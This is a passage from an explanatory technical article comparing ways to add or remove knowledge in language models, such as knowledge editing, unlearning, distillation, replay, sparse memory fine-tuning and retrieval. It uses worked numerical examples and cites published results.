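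Other recent unlearning methods also hold up fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removed knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on questions about removed news articles rose 9 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model never trained on the articles.

The same rounding could also remove a newly taught fact. Suppose the engineer at Halden teaches a model about Tomas Reyes with a small learning rate, and a colleague then quantizes the model to 4 bits. Many of the changed weights could round to the same values as before, and the model might name Maria Lund again. The studies above tested only the removal of knowledge, but rounding affects a small weight change the same way whatever the change was for. The engineer should therefore test the quantized model that people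 will use.

### What a student inherits

Distillation can pass on traits that don't appear in the training data, such as the fondness for owls in the earlier subliminal learning example.

The two-weight store shows how this can happen. The teacher and the student both start at $(2, 1)$ and answer 2 to the questions about Halden and Orrin. The teacher then learns that the Halden answer is 5, which moves its weights to $(5, 1)$ and its Orrin answer to 3.8. The student trains only on the Orrin question, with the teacher's 3.8 as the right answer. Its error is 1.8, so its weights change by $1.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44)$. Its Halden answer rises by 1.08, from 2 to 3.08, which is more than a third of the teacher's increase, even though the student never trained on a question about Halden.

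In this store, if the teacher's Halden answer changes by $a$, the student's changes by

$$a \, (k_1 \cdot k_2)^2$$

The overlap has two factors. One comes from the teacher's training, which changed the teacher's Orrin answer, and the other comes from the student's training, which changed the student's Halden answer. The square is never negative, so the student can only move in the same direction as the teacher.

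This works because both models represent the questions in the same way. A student that starts from different random weights will have its own keys, and so a different overlap between the two questions. The product of the two overlaps can then be positive or negative, so there is no consistent pull towards the teacher. Cloud and others, who introduced subliminal learning in 2025, found in their experiments that traits didn't pass reliably between models with different starting points. Students like the Minitron models, which begin as cut-down copies of the teacher, might therefore inherit more of its hidden traits than students that start from scratch.

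The starting weights also explain the best case for using distillation to control what a model keeps. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* begins with a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, that had learned only English. The researchers trained two students, the bilingual model itself and a model with random starting weights, to match the oracle's outputs in both languages. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle.

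They then trained all three models on Korean text. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. A model can therefore behave almost exactly as if it had never known Korean and still have much of that knowledge in its weights. Training a model with fresh weights to copy that behaviour does not transfer the knowledge.

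An engineer won't usually have an oracle, so the researchers instead used the bilingual model that had been through ordinary unlearning. Fresh students trained to imitate this model resisted relearning much better than the model itself did, in some cases almost as well as a model never trained on the unwanted material. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, although less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

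The students in these experiments were the same size as their teachers, so no model shrank. The unlearning step, not distillation, determined what was removed, and the students' fresh weights made the removal last.

The main drawback is the cost of training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

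Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy by training it to imitate the unlearned model. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal last better but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

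UNDO did less well on a more realistic task, removing knowledge about dangerous biology and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B. It again slowed relearning, but it lowered the score on general knowledge by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, using text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. Their experiments removed whole languages, skills and subjects. Removing one fact about Halden while keeping everything else about the company would be a much narrower task, and it would depend on a sufficiently precise unlearning method.

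### Pruning the update instead of the model

Pruning can give better control when it applies to the changes from fine-tuning and leaves the original weights alone. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, fine-tune a model as usual, then undo most of the weight changes. The model doesn't get any smaller. To decide which changes to keep, they give each one a score:

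$$S = |\Delta w| - \overline{|w|} \, \frac{|\Delta w|}{|w|}$$

Here $w$ is the original weight, $\Delta w$ is how much it changed, and $\overline{|w|}$ is the average size of the original weights in the same matrix. The first term favours large changes, which matter most for the new task. The second term penalises changes that are large relative to the original weight, which Huang and colleagues link to forgetting.

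Suppose the average size is 0.02 and two weights have both changed by 0.004. If the first started at 0.04, its score is $0.004 - 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. If the second started at 0.005, its score is $0.004 - 0.02 \times 0.8 = -0.012$, so the method undoes that change first. The formula gives a negative score to every change in a weight of below-average size, so in practice the method keeps large changes to weights that were already large. This fits the earlier result from Ye and colleagues, who improved factual recall by resetting the weights with the largest relative changes.

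In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. General ability here means the average score on exam questions in English and Chinese, mathematics and coding.

| Model | New task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | 62.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0 | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, pruned update | 89.7 | 62.4 |

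The pruned update kept all of the gain on the new task without damaging the model's general ability. However, full fine-tuning is an unusually weak baseline here. The fully fine-tuned model solved no coding problems, which suggests either that the training was very aggressive or that the model answered every question in the format of the new task. LoRA preserved general ability as well as the pruned update did, although it learned slightly less.

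Much of the benefit seems to come from undoing most of the changes, whichever rule selects them. Keeping only the largest 10% of changes, without the penalty for relative change, gave almost the same general ability on the two tasks for which Huang and colleagues report the comparison (61.8 either way on one task, and 62.1 against 62.9 on the other). With LoRA, fewer changes could be undone without hurting the new task. After training on reading comprehension, undoing 3% of the combined adapter's entries restored general ability from 59.5 to 62.0 with almost no loss on the new task, but undoing 90% lowered the new task's score from 64.8 to 45.6.

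The method also reduced forgetting during later training. When Llama 3 8B learned a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from 89.0% to 65.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 87.8% with pruned updates. That could help the Halden update last through later training on customer-service conversations. But the score depends only on the sizes of the weights and their changes, not on examples of what the model should keep. The method will therefore keep a large change to a large weight that teaches the model about Tomas Reyes, even if the same change spoils its answer about Orrin Mills.

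## Which methods give more precise control, and at what cost?

Plain fine-tuning damages other answers because its loss measures only the new examples. Most alternatives add some information about the answers that should stay the same, using a sample of other facts, a few old training examples or the model's own answers. Others change only weights that few answers depend on, or leave the weights unchanged.

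### Writing one fact into a matrix

The editing method ROME changes a single MLP matrix so that the key for one subject retrieves a new value. Following the recipe of Meng and colleagues, the Halden update would take three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$. The software runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Halden Foods", records the input to the matrix at the last token of the name, and averages the results.
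2. Find the value $v_*$. The software searches for an output of the matrix that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Halden Foods is" with "Tomas Reyes". A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Halden Foods is a" close to the old ones, so that the model still treats Halden as a food company.
3. Write the pair into the matrix by adding

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

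ROME's update points along $C^{-1}k_*$ rather than $k_*$, the direction of a plain training step. Here $C$ summarises the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. Of all the updates that give Halden exactly the value $v_*$, ROME's causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys.

In the two-weight store, suppose the sample contains the Orrin key and the river key once each. ROME then adds $(3, -0.88)$. The Halden answer becomes 5, the Orrin answer rises from 2 to 3.1, and the river answer falls from 1 to 0.12. The squared changes to the Orrin and river answers add up to about 2.0, compared with 3.2 for the plain step and 5.1 for the update that left the Orrin answer unchanged. ROME reduces this total by spreading the side effects over the sampled facts.

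### Protecting other facts with a projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule out damage to the sampled facts altogether. They allow only updates that have no effect on any protected key. The directions that meet this condition form the null space of the protected keys, and a projection matrix $P$ removes the rest of any proposed update. With $K_0$ for the protected keys,

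$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Suppose the engineer protects only the Orrin answer. The one direction that doesn't affect it is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and projecting the plain update $(3, 0)$ onto that direction gives $(1.92, -1.44)$. This keeps the Orrin answer at 2 but raises the Halden answer only to 3.92. AlphaEdit therefore looks for the best update within the null space. If we ignore its penalty on large changes, the best update is $(3, -2.25)$, the same one that left the Orrin answer unchanged before. If the engineer also protects the river question, no direction remains and the Halden answer can't change.

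A similar shortage affects real models. Fang and colleagues take their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but a key in Llama 3 8B has only 14,336 entries, so the protected keys could easily use every direction to some extent. The software treats a direction as free if the protected keys hardly use it. The proof that protected answers stay the same therefore holds only approximately in practice, and it doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

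The table shows the results of 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in groups of 100. MEMIT is related to ROME but spreads each change over several layers.

| Method | New answers | Rephrased questions | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

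An edit counts as successful here if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so guessing would score about 50. AlphaEdit clearly did best, but still lost more than 20 points on neighbouring facts. The fine-tuning row may understate what that method can do, since Yang and colleagues got much better results by cycling through the facts and training a well-chosen matrix.

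### Thousands of edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these success rates and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, the success rate had dropped to 48–49% in all four models they followed, no better than guessing. After 10,000 edits, it was still that low in two of them but had risen to 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J. They can't say whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation went wrong, and such a sharp rebound also casts some doubt on the low scores at 5,000 edits.

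The damage to Llama 3 8B's general abilities is easier to interpret. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and the model got worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the probabilities of the new answers looked fine. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a software fault caused the incoherence.

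How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. In Qwen2.5 3B, 99.8% of 2,000 edits succeeded, and the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 84% to 80%. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2, the success rate stayed below 50%. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the running total, and AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for this rescaling.

Much of the damage seems to come from making edits one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing, which solves for all the edits together, still works at 10,000 edits, where leading sequential methods do far worse. It proposes a sequential method that produces exactly the same weights as a single batch of all the edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the longest-lasting editing methods all rescale their gradients using running statistics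 from earlier edits. Without this step, the models collapse immediately. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and gives examples of old and new edits that still work after 20,000 edits.

A model can also learn the new answer without learning what follows from it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) addresses this by introducing each new fact in a story and training the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five rounds of edits, performance on earlier rounds declined modestly, and MMLU scores didn't fall.

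### Edits after later fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows how often the models gave the new answers after 100 edits from zsRE.

| Model and editor | After editing | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
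| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. Most of the training questions were multiple-choice, so some of the low scores may reflect a change in how the models answer rather than lost facts.

AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space because ordinary text doesn't use it. This explanation doesn't fit the overlap rule well, since a plain training step changes a matrix only along the keys of its training examples and should not change unused directions. Fine-tuning may instead have changed earlier layers, so that the edited subjects no longer produced the keys the edits relied on.

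Freezing the edited layers didn't stop fine-tuning from undoing some of the edits. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the other layers of Llama 2, the success rate of CounterFact edits made with AlphaEdit fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits and from 100% to 60% for 1,000. So the Halden engineer can't rely on freezing the weights that store the news about Reyes.

The paper also claims that training all layers harms the edits less than freezing the edited ones, with success rates of 98% and 91%. But these figures match its main results for GPT-2 XL. The corresponding figures for Llama 2 are 61% and 57%, which would mean freezing helped slightly.

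In the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, edits to common answers such as "English" tended to survive, while edits to rare ones tended to disappear. A model that lost an edit didn't always return to its original answer. For example, one that had learned "Philadelphia" in place of "Paris" output "London" after fine-tuning. A model that forgets Tomas Reyes might therefore give the name of someone who has never run Halden.

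### Training a few memory slots

ROME and AlphaEdit change a matrix that every question uses. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues instead built a model in which each question uses only a tiny part of one layer. They replaced the MLP in a middle layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter design with a table of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For every token, the layer compares the current internal state with the keys, selects the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups, and adds up their values, giving closer matches more weight.

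When training changes only the values in some slots, the model's answer stays exactly the same for any question where it reads none of those slots. But the model uses some slots for many kinds of text, for example to help with grammar, and training every slot it reads for a new fact still caused considerable forgetting.

Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that the new text uses unusually often. They rank them by TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

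$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \; \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the current batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general web text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those read the slot at least once. Suppose two slots each receive 2% of the current batch's reads. If 900 of 1,000 background batches read the first slot and only four read the second, the first scores 0.002 and the second scores 0.106, so the second is the better one to train.

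In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time from batches of paraphrases. Sparse memory fine-tuning trained 500 slots at each step and lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, by 11%. LoRA lowered it by 71% and full fine-tuning by 89%, although neither taught the model more of the new facts. The methods used different optimizers, but sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

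NaturalQuestions doesn't measure the effect on closely related facts. Questions about Halden and Orrin may use the same slots for chief executives in general, and those slots could look specific to Halden if the background text rarely discusses company leadership. An engineer could reduce this risk by adding text about other companies to the background sample.

The larger obstacle is that most existing models have no memory layer. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added memory to three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, first trained it on general conversations, and then taught the model to answer medical exam questions. Lower perplexity is better.

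| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Sparse memory prevented almost all the forgetting, but the model improved only about half as much as with LoRA, so the two methods weren't compared at the same level of learning. Adding the memory also made the model about 10.5% larger. Replacing the original MLPs with memory, instead of adding it alongside them, lowered the trivia score by 5 to 8 points.

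The same four researchers report better results from replacement in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). The model learned new facts quickly and forgot less than with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning taught the model little of the new task in that experiment, so it was a weak baseline.

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) presents a parameter-efficient method for ordinary models, based on research into how transformers store knowledge. It reports that the method preserves general abilities better than other parameter-efficient methods and learns new tasks about as well.

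### Replaying old examples

With replay, the new training data also includes examples of what the model should keep. This requires no special layer or formula. In the two-weight store, adding the Orrin question to the training set was enough for gradient descent to find an update that preserved the answer about Orrin.

Replaying a few old examples during training can greatly reduce forgetting. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings and completing code, with 5,000 examples of each. They replayed only 50 old examples with each new task. One version used the original answers, and another used the best of the model's own answers to old questions, as selected by the researchers. The table also includes self-distillation, which needs no old examples.

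| Method | Average loss on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.9 | 55.0 |
| Replay, original answers | 4.3 | 62.6 |
| Replay, model's own best answers | 2.3 | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | 1.0 | 61.2 |

With 500 old examples per task, the loss with the model's own best answers shrank to 0.65 points. The model's own worst answers protected earlier tasks less well than the original answers did. Since the worst answers were also the model's own, this result mainly shows that quality also matters. The paper instead concludes from it that using the model's own answers matters, not just their quality.

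Replay protects the facts an engineer thinks to include. For Halden, that could mean asking the model about a few hundred other companies, checking its answers and mixing them into the training set. This takes little work, but it may not protect what the model knows about companies outside the sample. An update that has to last also needs to be in the replay set whenever someone fine-tunes the model again.

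### Using the model as its own teacher

Training a model on its own answers tends to cause less forgetting, but a model that has never heard of Tomas Reyes can't produce his name. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get round this by putting the new information in the prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question $x$ together with a helpful text $c$, such as the news about Halden. The student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probability for each token closer to the teacher's, by reducing

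$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

If the student begins its answer with "Maria", the teacher, having read the news, gives "Tomas" a much higher probability at that point, and training shifts the student towards it. For words that the news doesn't affect, the two copies already roughly agree, so little changes. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward version of the KL.)

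Tests of the method used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were not in Qwen2.5 7B's pretraining data. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
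| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation performed almost as well as the model that was given the article. In separate tests with three skills, it also learned the new tasks without a significant loss of earlier abilities. But it took four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and about 2.5 times as much computation. It also needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned science questions less well this way than through supervised fine-tuning. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they were given no text.

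The evidence on longer sequences of tasks is mixed. In the replay study, self-distillation caused the least forgetting but held back learning on some tasks. It scored 27.8 on summarising meetings, compared with 59.2 for plain fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* tested a closely related method, SDPO, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. In SDPO, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempts. With a fixed teacher, the model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 33% to 56%, then fell to 34% by the end. When the teacher also changed quickly during training, the model collapsed during the third task. A model trained with the RL method GRPO learned mathematics less well but ended with higher scores than the original model in every area.

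The paper attributes the instability to a feedback loop in which the student model copies the teacher model's quirks and the updated teacher then reinforces them. Updating the teacher only once every ten steps made training on mathematics more stable.

### Choosing what pretraining stores

Data filtering keeps knowledge out of a model by removing texts on a chosen subject from the pretraining set. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents it as a way to give openly available models safeguards that resist tampering. The filtered model never learned the facts, so retraining on some of them can't uncover the rest. The main drawback is that removing another subject later requires pretraining the model again.

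Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, keeps the texts but controls which weights learn from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a successor called selective gradient masking. It reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and trains the model as follows:

- On texts about the subject, only the reserved weights may change.
- On other texts, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
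- After training, the engineer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Cloud's version blocks gradients at the model's internal states, which also disturbs the gradients of other weights and lets more unwanted knowledge reach them. The successor directly blocks changes to the weights.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. The feed-forward layers of these models consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. New experts learn the hazardous material, while the original experts train on general text without the new ones. The paper argues that the dangerous knowledge in the original experts then decays from lack of use. A retraining test like Deeb and Roger's would be a good way to check this, since unused knowledge can remain in the weights.

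These methods work on whole subjects and need labels for the relevant texts. They can't teach a model about Tomas Reyes, and removing every mention of Maria Lund and then pretraining a new model would be far too expensive for one appointment.

### Keeping the fact outside the weights

To make the Halden update with retrieval, the engineer only has to add the news about Reyes to a collection of documents and delete outdated pages. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and adds the closest passages to the prompt.

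*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* compared this with further training on raw text, using 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States in late 2023. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 |
| Trained on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 |
| Trained on the articles and ten paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 |
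| Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 |

Retrieval far outperformed fine-tuning, but the comparison used a weak form of fine-tuning. In the natural disasters experiment, training on raw articles also did very badly, while self-distillation nearly matched a model given the right article in its prompt. For facts that people ask about often, retrieval may now have only a small advantage over good training.

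That experiment also gave retrieval an advantage by always supplying the right article. A real search can miss it, particularly if the question doesn't mention the subject or the answer is scattered over many documents. The model can also fail to use a passage that the search finds. Llama 2 reached only 58.5% with retrieval, so one of these failures must have happened in many cases. If the search returns nothing about Reyes, the model will still answer "Maria Lund", because its weights haven't changed.

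Retrieval helps less when a question requires more than looking something up. On college chemistry questions, it raised Mistral's score only from 47% to 50%. Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval suits reasoning and coding, where it's hard to tell which document would help. Retrieval also adds a search and a longer prompt to every question, whereas a model only has to be trained on an update once.

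### The methods against the five tests

The table leaves out filtering and gradient routing because they can't add a fact. "Untested" means the studies described here didn't measure that property for new facts.

| Method | Takes hold | Carries over | Unrelated facts stay | General abilities survive | Lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99% at 2,000 edits, but fails in some models | Paraphrases yes, consequences often not | Clear losses among neighbouring facts | Decline after several thousand edits | Later fine-tuning often removes edits | Little computation, but needs adapting to each model |
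| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Yes | Reworded questions yes, consequences untested | Small loss on general questions, neighbours untested | Small losses | Through 1,000 facts in sequence | A model with memory layers |
| Replay | As with the fine-tuning it accompanies | As with the fine-tuning it accompanies | Mainly what the examples cover | Much smaller losses across tasks | If later training replays the fact | Old examples, or checked answers from the model |
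| Self-distillation | 89% with every detail correct | 98% on indirect questions | Untested | Good after one task, mixed after several | Untested | 2.5 times the computation and a capable model |
| Retrieval | If the search finds the fact and the model uses it | Very well with the right article | Weights unchanged | Weights unchanged | Until someone changes the document | A search and a longer prompt for every question |
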